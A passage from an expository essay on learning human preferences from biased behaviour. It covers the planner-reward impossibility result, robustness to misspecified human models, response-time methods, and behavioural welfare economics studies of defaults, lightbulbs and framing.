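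Christiano starts from the fact that programmers can normally tell whether a model of behaviour is improving because its predictions become more accurate. But a perfectly accurate model of a beginner at chess makes the same blunders she does. To play better on her behalf, a machine needs information about which of her moves were mistakes, and predicting her moves more accurately won't provide it. He concluded that the model of human error is "the main affair" and not a detail to add later.

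He expected simple error models to work in narrow domains such as driving to a destination, where people are close to rational. He doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company, and thought that describing how humans fall short of their goals might be as hard as describing all of human behaviour. He also didn't expect science to solve the problem by discovering what the brain is "really" optimising, since the most likely answer is something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone means by a person's preferences.

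### Does the simplest explanation win?

When two theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this rule doesn't help here, even though the theory that a woman secretly hates driving and always does the opposite of what she wants sounds needlessly complicated. They measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

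Adding one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns a program for any pair that fits into a program for the person's behaviour, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The three pairs in the table are among the simplest that fit, because each can be built from the behaviour in a few steps and so hardly exceeds this minimum. The rational pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and its planner takes the action with the highest reward. The indifferent pair uses her behaviour as the planner and sets every reward to zero.

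Reversing any pair of planner and reward function takes only two minus signs, so the reversed pair is nearly as simple as the original. Even if somebody found the correct pair, simplicity would barely distinguish it from one in which the person wants exactly the opposite.

These proofs depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language where the intended pair is a single character and everything else is very long, so the results apply only to languages where basic operations, such as changing a sign, have short programs.

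It remains to show that the intended pair is more complicated than the three in the table. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture this but do not prove it. They point out that a realistic account of human bias needs a lot of detail. In one well-known experiment, people would pay more for goods if the last digits of their social security number were high. A full account of a person would have to include how strongly such irrelevant numbers affect her and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

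People also disagree about what counts as a bias. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, participants disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If an account of someone's biases depends on such judgments, it contains information that isn't in her behaviour.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, replied that Occam's razor might be enough. He accepted that the three pairs are simple, but objected that the intended pair can be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour, if that behaviour actually comes from a planner pursuing a reward function. The other pairs contain the behaviour as a component. If the shortest program for that component runs the intended planner on the intended reward function, a search that starts with the shortest programs will find the intended pair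 first.

He also thought the argument proved too much, because it would apply to physics as well. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and they too could invent silly pairs, such as an empty universe with a law that lists everything that will ever happen. Few people conclude from this that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

Armstrong answered that the intended pair has to contain more information than the behaviour. Anyone who had the pair could calculate which actions are biased and by how much, for instance that being swayed by a random number is a bias while paying extra for nicer chocolate isn't. If some simple rule could extract that information from behaviour, the intended pair might be as simple as Kokotajlo hoped. But nobody has found such a rule, which Armstrong took as evidence that none exists. He also thought that the comparison with physics failed, because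 physicists with unlimited data and reasoning ability could finish their work, whereas a learner with a complete policy would still have to decide how to divide it. Kokotajlo replied that physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, which they can't learn from a record of events.

Kokotajlo's first objection identifies a real gap, because only a conjecture supports the claim that the intended pair is too complicated. The reversed pair is harder for him to dismiss. Rival physical theories usually predict different results for some experiment that is possible in principle, but a pair and its reversal predict the same behavior under all conditions.

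Small differences in length can matter, because the usual way of turning program length into probability halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. Ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less probable. But which pair is shorter could depend on whether "take the highest" or "take the lowest" has the shorter program in the chosen language, which has nothing to do with what the person wants.

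Kokotajlo himself suspected that Occam's razor was insufficient, for a different reason. The simplest account of a human brain probably doesn't divide into a planner and a reward function. It may have many components, and people could disagree about which of them a machine should serve and which it should improve on. He described someone who says she cares about the poor but gives little, and gives it conspicuously and to ineffective charities. One theory is that she wants to help and has several biases. A simpler theory is that she wants to look generous. Some people would accept the simpler theory and others would think it unfair, even if they agreed on every fact about her donations.

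*Preferences as an instinctive stance*, a follow-up to the Occam paper, treats attributing preferences as an attitude that people take towards each other. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we treat things as having beliefs and desires because this helps us predict them. In the follow-up, the purpose is instead to find out what somebody wants so that we can help her get it. This explains why accurate predictions can't be the only test of an attribution, though it doesn't make the attribution arbitrary.

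Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. A programmer might label a few examples of biases and hope that the learner generalises correctly. That could work if biases resemble each other more than they resemble preferences. But racial prejudice and being swayed by a random number have little in common, and some biases may look much more like ordinary tastes than like other biases.

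A learner could also compare what people do with what they approve of. Someone who keeps choosing small immediate rewards may disapprove of doing so, which hints at a bias. The comparison would miss a bias that affects both her actions and her approval, and the learner would still have to assume that approval is the better guide to her preferences.

### The cost of a slightly wrong model

Any planner a learner must assume will be at least slightly wrong, because nobody has a perfect model of people. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) showed in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, an arbitrarily small error in the model can ruin the estimate of the reward, but that under a condition that many models satisfy, a small error in the model guarantees a small error in the reward.

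In one example where learning fails, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Her reward function depends on a single unknown, θ. She prefers low numbers if θ is close to 0 and high numbers if it is close to 1. The learner assumes that she picks numbers with higher rewards more often. This is almost right, but when θ is close to 0, she is a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick a number from one tiny interval at the top of the range. If the interval covers a trillionth of the range, she still picks from it less than once in a thousand times, so the model describes her choices well. But if the only choice the learner observes comes from that interval, it infers that she prefers high numbers when she prefers low ones.

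The theorem extends this to any dataset when the possible actions form a continuous range. Whatever choices the learner has seen, there could be a person whose behaviour is as close as you like to the model in every situation, but whose quirks appear in exactly those choices. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirks have to match the data, which are untypical of the person. A random sample of the person's choices would rarely be so untypical. This guarantee is weaker for a sample selected by what people chose, like the interviews on buses, because rare choices can then make up much of the data.

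The reassuring theorem is about averages over random samples. Write θ* for the true reward parameters, θ̃ for the inferred ones, π* for the person's real policy and π̃ for the assumed one. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

where the last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's behaviour and the model, averaged over the situations she actually gets into. The number c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values. With unlimited data, the reasoning is short. The true parameters fit almost as well as any parameters could, because the model is nearly right. If the fit worsens sharply away from its best point, parameters that fit almost equally well must be close together, so the inferred parameters are close to the true ones.

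If two options are equally good, the Bradley-Terry model predicts a 50–50 split. If a person instead picks the first option 57% of the time, the divergence is about 0.01, and the learner infers a utility gap of 0.28 instead of zero. If the true gap is 3, the model predicts that the person will pick the better option 95% of the time. If the person picks it 92% of the time, the divergence is again about 0.01, but the learner infers a gap of 2.4, an error twice as large. The number c is smaller when one option nearly always wins.

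The theorem relies on a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly requires that if people choose an action less as a reward rises, they don't choose it more as the reward rises further. For example, if raising the reward of chocolate makes someone choose vanilla less, raising it again shouldn't bring her back to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a three-by-three grid where this plausible condition fails. Moving up is the best action when the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is in between, so a person who moves up could have either a low or a high reward in mind.

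They tested the theory in simulations of people who underestimated the chance of slipping on a grid, cared too little about the future or were still learning a task. In each case, the error in the inferred reward grew no faster than the error in the model of the person. They also had 10 people play Lunar Lander, a game where players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching pads off to one side. A learner that assumed near-perfect piloting was wrong about where they were trying to land, and its estimates improved as the researchers mixed in more of a model trained to imitate the players.

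The same work also gives formulas that limit how much harm particular biases can do, but the limits are very loose. One formula covers people who discount the future too heavily. In the grid simulations, there are five actions, the goal is worth 3, and a reward one step later counts for 98% of its value. For a person who counts it at 90%, the formula gives an upper limit of 1,200 on the divergence, although a divergence of 1 would already mean a poor model.

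None of this contradicts the impossibility theorem, because Hong and colleagues assume that the right model of the person would identify a single true reward. Their bound also depends on the distance between the model and what the person does given her true reward, and nobody can measure that distance without knowing the reward. In the game, the researchers knew where the pad was. Using such tasks to learn how people plan is a separate method, and it works only if people show the same biases in tasks where the researchers don't know the goal.

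### Separating goals from beliefs about the future

Some assumptions let a learner separate particular kinds of error from preferences. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) consider people who choose between short clips of behaviour and have false beliefs about what will happen next. The original experiments by Christiano and colleagues scored each clip by adding up the rewards within it. But a chess player who likes a clip in which her side captures the queen probably likes it because she thinks the capture will help her win, not because she values queens for themselves.

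Marklund and Van Roy therefore score a clip by its bootstrapped return:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$$

The sum is over the rewards r for the actions in the clip. V is how well the person expects things to go from the situation where the clip ends, and she may be wrong.

Suppose someone wants a robot to reach some treasure and wrongly believes that walking off the left edge of a grid takes it to the right edge, near the treasure. She will like clips that end at the left edge. A learner that assumes she knows the layout may conclude that she values the left edge itself. With the bootstrapped return, the learner can attribute her liking for these clips to V, the value she expects after a clip ends, and still infer that she only wants the treasure.

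The theorem assumes that some reward function captures her preferences among complete futures. It also assumes that she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the whole future she imagines following from it, and that the clip influences that future only temporarily. Under these assumptions, if r and V together reproduce her preferences between clips, then r is correct, whatever she believes. This is easiest to see when two clips end in the same situation, because V is then the same for both and only the rewards can explain her choice.

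Two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the corner of a five-by-five grid, but one believed the robot could pass through the walls and emerge on the other side. Although they made different choices, the learner recovered the same reward function from both. The learner needed about 15,000 comparisons of short clips to bring the typical error down to a tenth of the range of rewards. Exaggerating the simulated person's expectations slowed learning considerably, and showing only clips that ended in the same place sped it up.

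The theorem handles noise as well as false beliefs, as long as the person picks the clip she prefers more than half the time for every pair. This condition excludes most of what researchers on this subject call bias. For example, a labeller who prefers right answers but picks confident wrong ones 73% of the time violates it. The false beliefs must also be about what happens after the clip. If the person misunderstands what happened during the clip, the method cannot separate her mistake from her goals.

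Marklund and Van Roy also show what happens if people choose by bootstrapped return but the learner adds up only the rewards within each clip. Suppose a robot can turn left, which is worth 0 to the person, or right, which is worth 0.5. Each clip ends in a promising place (V = 1) or a poor one (V = −1). Applying the Bradley-Terry formula to her bootstrapped returns gives the following choices.

| Comparison | Scores | How often she picks the left turn |
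|---|---|---|
| Left turn to the promising place, right turn to the poor one | 1 and −0.5 | 82% |
| Left turn to the poor place, right turn to the promising one | −1 and 1.5 | 8% |

The learner ignores V, so it treats both rows as comparisons between turning left and turning right. If the rows are equally common, the left turn wins 45% of the time, and the learner correctly ranks the right turn higher, but by 0.2 instead of 0.5. Once the first row makes up more than 57% of the data, the left turn wins most comparisons and the ranking reverses. This can happen even if the person's expectations are accurate and the data is unlimited. Whoever collects the data can make the learner rank the two turns either way by choosing which clips to show more often.

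Economists more often deal with beliefs by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's expectations match the real probabilities. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes this as a strong assumption. With it, an economist can estimate the probabilities from data, treat them as what the person believed, and attribute the remaining pattern in the person's choices to rewards. But if the woman who drives to work overestimates train delays, the economist will mistake her error for a dislike of trains.

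### Response times

A learner can also record how long people take to choose. In 2021, Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer showed in *Time Will Tell* that response times can reveal preferences that noisy choices alone leave uncertain. They assume that a person's sense of the difference in value between two options varies from moment to moment but is right on average, and that people decide faster when the difference feels larger.

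The bank customer from earlier picks plan A over plan B on the 60% of visits when the page recommends A. Her choices alone don't show whether the recommendation or the warning affects her more, or which plan has the higher average utility. Response times can add this information.

Suppose she takes four seconds to act on a felt difference of 1 and two seconds to act on a difference of 2. If the recommendation puts A ahead by 2 and the warning puts it behind by 1, she chooses A quickly and B slowly. After three seconds she has chosen A on 60% of visits and B on none, and after four seconds A still leads by 60% to 40%. Alós-Ferrer and his co-authors proved that if she has chosen A at least as often as B by every possible time limit, A's average utility is at least as high as B's. This follows because faster choices indicate larger differences, so differences above any given size favour A at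 least as often as B.

If the sizes are reversed, B leads 40% to 0% after three seconds, and A leads 60% to 40% after four. Neither plan stays ahead, so the theorem doesn't establish which has the higher average utility. That is better than wrongly concluding that A does, as a learner might if it only counted choices.

The method handles noise, including lopsided noise, but not bias. An influence that always pushes choices the same way becomes part of the average utility and looks like a taste. In the example, the customer's average utility still depends on how often the bank shows the warning. Decision speed can also mislead. A man who drives to work out of habit decides instantly, and the method would count that as a strong preference for driving. Agan and her co-authors instead took quick decisions as a sign of prejudice.

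### Results from 2026

More recent theorems also recover preferences by assuming limits on people's mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to get what she wants. An algorithm that assumes only that her average mistake shrinks to zero over time can learn which action she prefers in each situation, but in general nothing more. It can't determine whether her second choice is nearly as good or disastrous, which matters when her first choice is unavailable.

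Under the stronger assumption that she chooses according to the many-option version of the Bradley-Terry formula, the same work gives a limit on the error in every reward, and that limit depends on how often she visited each situation. But to follow that formula exactly, she would have to know the value of every action, and people who are still learning don't. Both results apply only to mistakes that fade with practice, so they don't cover someone who never stops overestimating train delays.

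*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) applies the same caution to RLHF, where comparisons only partly determine the reward function. The survey says the resulting systems may be useful, but warns against treating a learned reward as a measure of people's welfare without a reason to interpret it that way.

If everyone in a population obeys expected utility, the shares of people choosing each gamble determine the distribution of preferences in that population. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) shows that this is also true if everyone's choices follow a model of disappointment aversion, which extends expected utility with one number for how people react to the prospect of disappointment. Economists could therefore estimate how disappointment-averse a population is from its choices alone. But the theorem assumes that this aversion is part of what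 people want. Someone who turns down a good gamble because she would hate to lose may be expressing a preference, or she may be overestimating how bad losing would feel, and the estimate would be the same in both cases.

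## Can varying the framing show which choices to trust?

Because behaviour alone can't separate preferences from biases, a learner has to assume something about which choices to trust. Behavioural welfare economics, the study of what makes people better off when they choose inconsistently, offers the fairly modest assumption that someone who chooses the same option under every frame prefers it. To use this assumption, researchers observe people choosing between the same options under several frames and decide which observations should count.

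### Ranking options by what people never choose

The economists Bernheim and Rangel set out the standard version of this approach in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008; final version published 2009). They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is an "ancillary condition", their term for a frame. The time of the decision, the order of the options and the default option are all ancillary conditions.

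To decide whether a feature is ancillary, they suggest imagining that a planner chooses for the person. A red car is still red if the planner picks it, so its colour is part of the option. Choosing on the spur of the moment is ancillary, because that feature of her decision disappears when the planner decides for her. Economists can disagree about where to draw this line, and the method works wherever they draw it.

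Option x then counts as better than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available:

$$x\,P^{*}\,y\quad\text{if}\quad y\notin C(X,d)\ \text{for every}\ (X,d)\ \text{in}\ \mathcal{G}\ \text{with}\ x,y\in X$$

Here C(X, d) is the set of options she is willing to choose in that situation. The welfare-relevant domain, 𝒢, is the set of choice situations that the economist uses to judge her welfare.

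The definition doesn't depend on how often she faces each situation. If she chooses y even once when x is available, x no longer ranks above y, even if she chooses x a thousand other times. So the query distribution, which determined the Bradley-Terry utilities of the bank's savings plans, matters here only because it determines which situations she faces.

This ranking can't be circular. Suppose it put a above b, b above c and c above a. Offered all three, she couldn't choose b because a is available, or c because b is, or a because c is. But she has to choose something, so the circle is impossible. The proof needs a choice from all three options, which learners who collect only pairwise comparisons don't have. If she picks a over b, b over c and c over a, the ranking they build from those pairs is circular. If they also saw her pick a from all three, c would no longer rank above a, and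 the circle would be broken.

Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any ranking that orders more pairs than this one must, for at least one choice that counts, place another available option above the one she picked.

### When a frame reverses a choice

The bank customer from earlier picks plan A over plan B when the page recommends A, and B over A when the page prints a warning about A's fees. She picks each plan over the other under some frame, so neither ranks higher. The same is true of A and C. Taken literally, the definition doesn't rank B above C either, since she picks C one time in ten. A learner with noisy data would have to relax "never" to something like "less than half the time under every frame". That would rank B above C but still leave A unranked.

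The number of options can also reverse a choice. In an example that Bernheim and Rangel base loosely on an experiment, a shopper picks strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. The ranking therefore puts neither taking the jam nor taking nothing above the other. Perhaps she doesn't really want jam, or perhaps thirty jars are too many to think about.

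Adding a situation to the welfare-relevant domain can remove rankings but never create them, so an experimenter who tried every conceivable frame might end up with none. Removing situations has the opposite effect, so an economist who wants more rankings has to find reasons to discard some of the choices.

### Removing suspect choices

Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice if the person misunderstood her options. Suppose someone chooses x after hearing both options described, but chooses y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark when she had to read, the choice of x is the better guide to her preferences. They also mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. These visitors evidently haven't noticed the traffic coming from the right, so stepping into the road doesn't show that they want to be hit.

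In both examples, the reason to discard the choice is evidence about what the person knew or noticed. Bernheim and Rangel would accept tests of her knowledge, her own account of what she overlooked, or findings from psychology and neuroscience. They define a mistake as a choice in a suspect situation that conflicts with her choices in situations that aren't suspect. The error is in how she understands her options, not in what she picks given that understanding. If nearly all of someone's choices are suspect, as with severe dementia, they suggest using the choices of similar people whose judgment is sound.

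At the bank, all three plans charge the same fees. If the customer says, after reading the warning, that A costs more than the others, that is a good reason to discard the visits with the warning. On the remaining visits she always picks A, so A ranks first. But the recommendation may mislead her too, if she thinks the bank has looked at her finances and found that A suits her. Discarding the visits with the recommendation instead puts A last, and discarding both kinds leaves no evidence about A. A's rank therefore depends on which frame is treated as misleading, and deciding that well requires evidence about her beliefs.

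A person can't settle which of her own choices to respect by choosing between them. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that a choice between choices is just one more choice, with its own frame. Suppose that on Thursday she chooses an apple for Friday's lunch, but on Friday she chooses cake. If someone asks her on Thursday which choice should stand, she is again deciding a day ahead, as she was when she chose the apple. Her answer therefore can't show whether choices made in advance are better than choices made in the moment.

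They also see problems with trusting whichever choice is more common. There is no natural way to count frames, since a web designer could write fifty versions of the warning and only one recommendation. Counting visits would put A first only because the bank shows the recommendation on 60% of them, so the ranking would again depend on the sample. A rare frame may also be the best one, if people often misunderstand their options unless somebody explains them in a particular way.

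### Counting the people who ignore the frame

To check whether a person's choices change with the frame, an economist must observe her under more than one frame, but most datasets record each person only once. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018 working paper; final version 2020) shows how to get around this when the goal is to learn about a group.

Suppose 60% of employees enrol in a savings plan when they have to opt in, and 90% are in the plan when they have to opt out. Anyone who opts in has gone against the default, and would presumably also stay in the plan if enrolment were automatic. So 60% would enrol under either default. By the same reasoning, the 10% who opt out would never have opted in. That leaves 30% who do whatever the default is. Of the 70% who ignore the default, the share who prefer to enrol is

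$$\frac{Y(0)}{Y(0)+1-Y(1)}=\frac{0.6}{0.6+0.1}\approx 0.86$$

where Y(0) is the enrolment rate when people must opt in and Y(1) is the rate when they must opt out. The calculation doesn't require anyone to know which employees ignore the default.

This method needs four assumptions. The default must not change what employees want, as it might if they took it as advice from their employer. Which default an employee faces must be unrelated to how she would choose, which is true if the employer assigns defaults at random. Employees who choose the same way under both defaults must prefer what they choose. Finally, making an option the default must never cause anyone to reject it.

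A few contrarians wouldn't distort the estimate much. Suppose 5% of employees enrol only if they have to opt in, because they dislike having the decision made for them. Then 55% always enrol and 5% never do, so about 92% of the people who ignore the default prefer enrolment, rather than the estimated 86%. Goldin and Reck prove that contrarians always pull the estimate towards 50%, so an estimate above 50% is still a lower limit on the share of this group that prefers enrolment.

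The assumption that consistent people prefer what they choose is harder to defend. An employee who never saves because she gives too little thought to retirement will refuse the plan under both defaults, and the method will treat her refusal as her preference. Varying a frame can reveal only the mistakes that frame causes. Goldin and Reck say that their method, like ordinary revealed preference, gets preferences wrong when a bias is the same under every frame they observe.

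### What do the people who follow the default want?

The 86% doesn't measure the preferences of the 30% who follow the default. If q is the share of them who prefer to enrol, the share of all employees who prefer to enrol is 0.6 + 0.3q. This ranges from 60% if none of the default-followers prefer to enrol to 90% if all do, and the enrolment rates can't narrow the range.

The simplest extra assumption is that people who follow the default want the same things as everyone else, which gives 86% for the whole workforce. But there are good reasons to doubt this assumption. If overruling a default takes effort, people will do it when they have a lot to gain, and employees who would benefit from the plan may have more at stake than those who wouldn't.

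Goldin and Reck suggest comparing similar people. Suppose half the employees are badly paid, and 40% of them enrol when they must opt in and 90% when they must opt out. Among the well paid, the rates are 80% and 90%. The formula implies that 80% of badly paid employees who ignore the default want to save, compared with 89% of well-paid ones. Applying each figure to everyone in the same pay group gives 84% for the whole workforce. This is slightly below the 86% found without splitting employees by pay, because most of the people who follow the default are badly paid. The 84% estimate is right only if, within each pay group, following the default is unrelated to wanting to save.

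Another approach is to change how many people follow the default without changing what they want, for instance by shortening the form or allowing more time. Goldin and Reck call such a change a decision quality instrument. Suppose the employer gives a shorter form to a random half of its staff, and in that half 70% enrol when they must opt in and 85% when they must opt out. The share of people who ignore the default has risen from 70% to 85%. Of the additional 15%, 10 points are people who want to enrol and 5 are people who don't, so two thirds of them prefer enrolment. That is well below the 86% among the original 70%, so we shouldn't assume that people who follow the default want the same things as those who ignore it. The preferences of the remaining 15% are still unknown, but the possible range for the share of the whole workforce that prefers enrolment has narrowed to between 70% and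 85%.

Goldin and Reck applied their method to 9,887 employees of a large American insurance and health care firm that introduced automatic enrolment in its pension plan in April 1998. Participation was 49% among people hired before the change and 86% among those hired after. The employer hadn't assigned the defaults at random, but the two groups were similar in pay, age, sex and race. About 63% of employees ignored the default, and 78% of those preferred to enrol. The table shows how the estimate for all employees depends on what the researchers assume about the rest.

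| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who prefer to enrol | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| They want the same as other employees | 78% | 78% |
| They want the same as others of the same pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| They follow the default when they have little to gain by overruling it | 56% | 69% |

Groups of employees who were more likely to ignore the default were also more likely to prefer enrolment. This counts against the assumption that people who follow the default are like everyone else. The other two estimates, 75% and 69%, are close even though they rest on quite different accounts of why people follow defaults, which is some reassurance that a majority wanted to enrol.

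Among employees under 30 who earned less than $20,000, most of those who ignored the default preferred not to enrol. They may have been short-sighted, in which case the method has recorded a bias as a preference. But employees who left within two years lost the employer's contributions, so refusing made more sense for anyone who expected to leave soon. Goldin and Reck found that groups whose members more often stayed for two years had a much stronger preference for enrolment. That fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out short-sightedness, because people who change jobs often may also be more short-sighted about saving.

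### Informed choice as the standard

Goldin and Reck's approach doesn't require a frame in which everyone chooses well. If researchers are confident that they have such a frame, they can use the choices made in it as the standard for everyone and measure how far other choices depart from them. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, did this with lightbulbs, treating as correct the choices people made after learning about energy costs. In Bernheim and Rangel's terms, this restricts the welfare-relevant domain to informed choices.

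At the time, American shoppers could choose between traditional incandescent bulbs and compact fluorescent ones, which used a quarter of the electricity and lasted about eight times as long. A fluorescent bulb saved about $5 a year, or about $40 over its life, but only 28% of the household sockets that could hold one did. Perhaps people didn't know how much they could save, or they disliked fluorescent bulbs. Several governments had already banned traditional bulbs, partly because they believed buyers were making a mistake.

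In an online experiment with a nationally representative sample, participants chose between fluorescent and traditional bulbs at a range of relative prices, with real stakes. A random group then received information about energy costs, and everyone chose again. Before the information, participants would pay an average of $2.90 more for a fluorescent bulb than for a traditional one. The information raised what they would pay for a fluorescent bulb by an average of $2.30, and it raised the market share of fluorescent bulbs by about 12 percentage points at ordinary shop prices.

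To treat the $2.30 as the size of people's mistake, Allcott and Taubinsky assume that the information was a "pure nudge", meaning that it informed everyone who was uninformed, drew everyone's full attention to energy costs, and had no other effect. The true mistake is larger if some participants ignored the information, and smaller if some chose fluorescent bulbs because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. The researchers designed the information to avoid such pressure and to make sure people understood it, but they call the pure nudge assumption "perhaps the greatest weakness" of their approach.

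A change in sales doesn't measure the size of the mistake. If information makes everybody value a bulb $2 more, but nobody was within $2 of switching, sales won't change at all. So the researchers had participants choose at many different prices, which let them estimate the mistake for the people whose choices a subsidy would change. These are the people who matter in deciding how large the subsidy should be. The researchers calculated that the best subsidy was about $3, slightly more than many electricity companies offered.

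The same data counted against a ban. Many participants who had chosen traditional bulbs would still pay substantially more for them after receiving the information. These people weren't mistaken by the standard of informed choice, and in most of the researchers' calculations a ban would cost them more than everyone else would gain. The calculations left out harm to the environment, which could still justify a ban.

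A second experiment, at a large home improvement chain, randomly gave some shoppers information and some a subsidy. The information had no statistically significant effect on market share, and the researchers put the largest plausible effect at about 5 percentage points. Shoppers who weren't given the information may have found it elsewhere in the shop, in which case real buyers were making smaller mistakes than the online participants. Or a busy shop may have distracted the people who did receive it, in which case their choices weren't fully informed and don't meet the standard. These explanations have opposite implications for how biased shoppers are, and we can't tell from sales figures which is right.

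### Is there an underlying preference to recover?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, reject the idea behind much of this work that a perfectly rational agent is trapped inside each person. They argue that economists who correct people's choices for bias picture this agent as having consistent preferences, which a psychological shell distorts before they show up in choices. These economists assume that the agent is rational and that its wishes are the ones that count, but they offer no psychological account of how it forms its preferences.

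Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and asked whether they would sell it for those sums. The median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, so the difference looks irrational. But that doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high. Both groups understood what they were valuing, so there is no missing information that would correct their choices, and neither frame is obviously the one to discard.

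The theory of rational choice doesn't settle such questions either. In a version of the Allais paradox, people first choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500,000 with a 10% chance, $500,000 with an 89% chance and nothing with a 1% chance. They then choose between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000. Many prefer the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the 10% chance of $2,500,000 in the second. These preferences violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory, because the second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $500,000 removed from both options. Changing either answer would restore consistency, and the theory gives no basis for deciding which to change.

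Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy companies sell the same electricity at different tariffs, customers presumably want to pay less, so one who picks a more expensive tariff has made an error. Her choice can be compared with an objective ranking, but no such ranking exists for a choice between a mug and $5, or between an apple and a chocolate bar. Lightbulbs are a mixed case, because a buyer can be wrong about what a bulb costs to run but not about whether she likes the light.

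Bernheim and Rangel can reply that their method doesn't involve an inner agent. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2009) defends the method as one that defines welfare directly by choice, without unverifiable assumptions about what people really want. Suppose the same student would value the mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling. Under both frames she takes the mug over $2 and $10 over the mug, so the method ranks the mug above $2 and below $10. For amounts between $3.12 and $7.12, her choice depends on the frame, so the method leaves the mug and the money unranked. It avoids the objection by giving no answer in exactly the cases that Infante and colleagues have in mind.

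Goldin and Reck's method allows the same response. They note that anyone who thinks inconsistent people have no preference worth recovering can stop at the figure for consistent people. In the savings example, that means reporting that 86% of the people who ignore the default prefer to enrol, and making no claim about what the other 30% of the workforce want. The objection applies only if researchers also estimate a preference for that 30%.

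*The Econ within or the Econ above* tries to defend that further step. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how well someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. An economist can then ask which preferences would make a person's attitudes coherent, without supposing that a perfect reasoner inside her already holds them. This answers the charge of implausible psychology, but more than one set of preferences may be coherent. A student could make her attitudes to the mug coherent by valuing it at $3.12, $7.12 or something in between.

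The philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of the critics' targets, accepts corrected preferences as a way to measure welfare but has serious reservations about using nudges to steer people towards them. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), a reply to his comments, Infante and colleagues acknowledged that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they were criticising. A learner's guess about someone's preferences can likewise be good enough to inform a recommendation without being good enough to justify overriding her choice.

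Thoma (2020) calls the critique of the inner agent powerful and asks how economists can still measure welfare without imposing their own views of what is good for people. Sugden's answer is to stop basing economics on the satisfaction of preferences. Collins's review of Sugden's book, *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*, describes his alternative as contractarian, which means judging arrangements by whether the people living under them could agree to them. People can value having more opportunities even if their choices among them are inconsistent. But this approach doesn't produce a utility function. A learner that adopted it would let the student choose between the mug and the $5, which is possible only when she is there.

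## Can a bias be measured on questions with known answers and then removed?

A customer who picks the more expensive of two electricity tariffs has made a mistake, because we know she wants to pay less. A learner could use tasks like this to correct for bias in two stages. It first watches people where it knows their goal, such as in a game with a stated score, and measures how their choices differ from those that would best serve that goal. Where the goal is unknown, it then looks for one that would explain people's choices if they make the same kinds of mistakes.

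Suppose a developer shows a labeller pairs of equally correct quiz answers, one confident and one hesitant, and she picks the confident one 73% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, confidence then adds about 1 point to an answer's score. On a question with no answer key, she picks a confident answer over a hesitant one 60% of the time, so the confident answer appears to score 0.4 higher. Subtracting the point for confidence puts the hesitant answer ahead by 0.6, so without the bias she would presumably pick it 64% of the time.

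This correction can go wrong in two ways. The developer may be mistaken about the labeller's goal in the quiz, since a labeller who earns a fixed sum per answer may care more about finishing quickly than about being right. Confidence may also affect her differently on questions without an answer key. If it adds only 0.3 points there, she really thinks the confident answer is slightly better, and the correction reverses a ranking that was right.

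In Mindermann and Armstrong's terms, the first stage uses a known reward function to learn the planner, and the second uses that planner to infer an unknown reward function. This requires assuming that the planner stays the same from one task to the next.

### Inferring preferences and named biases together

A learner without any tasks whose goals are known can instead start from a list of likely biases and estimate the strength of each along with the preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) did this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter multiplies the value of a reward after a delay d by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures her impatience. If k is 1 and delays are in days, $100 now is worth 100 to her and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so she prefers the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.2 and $110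 in 31 days is worth 3.4, so she plans to wait for the $110 and then changes her mind when she can have the $100 immediately.

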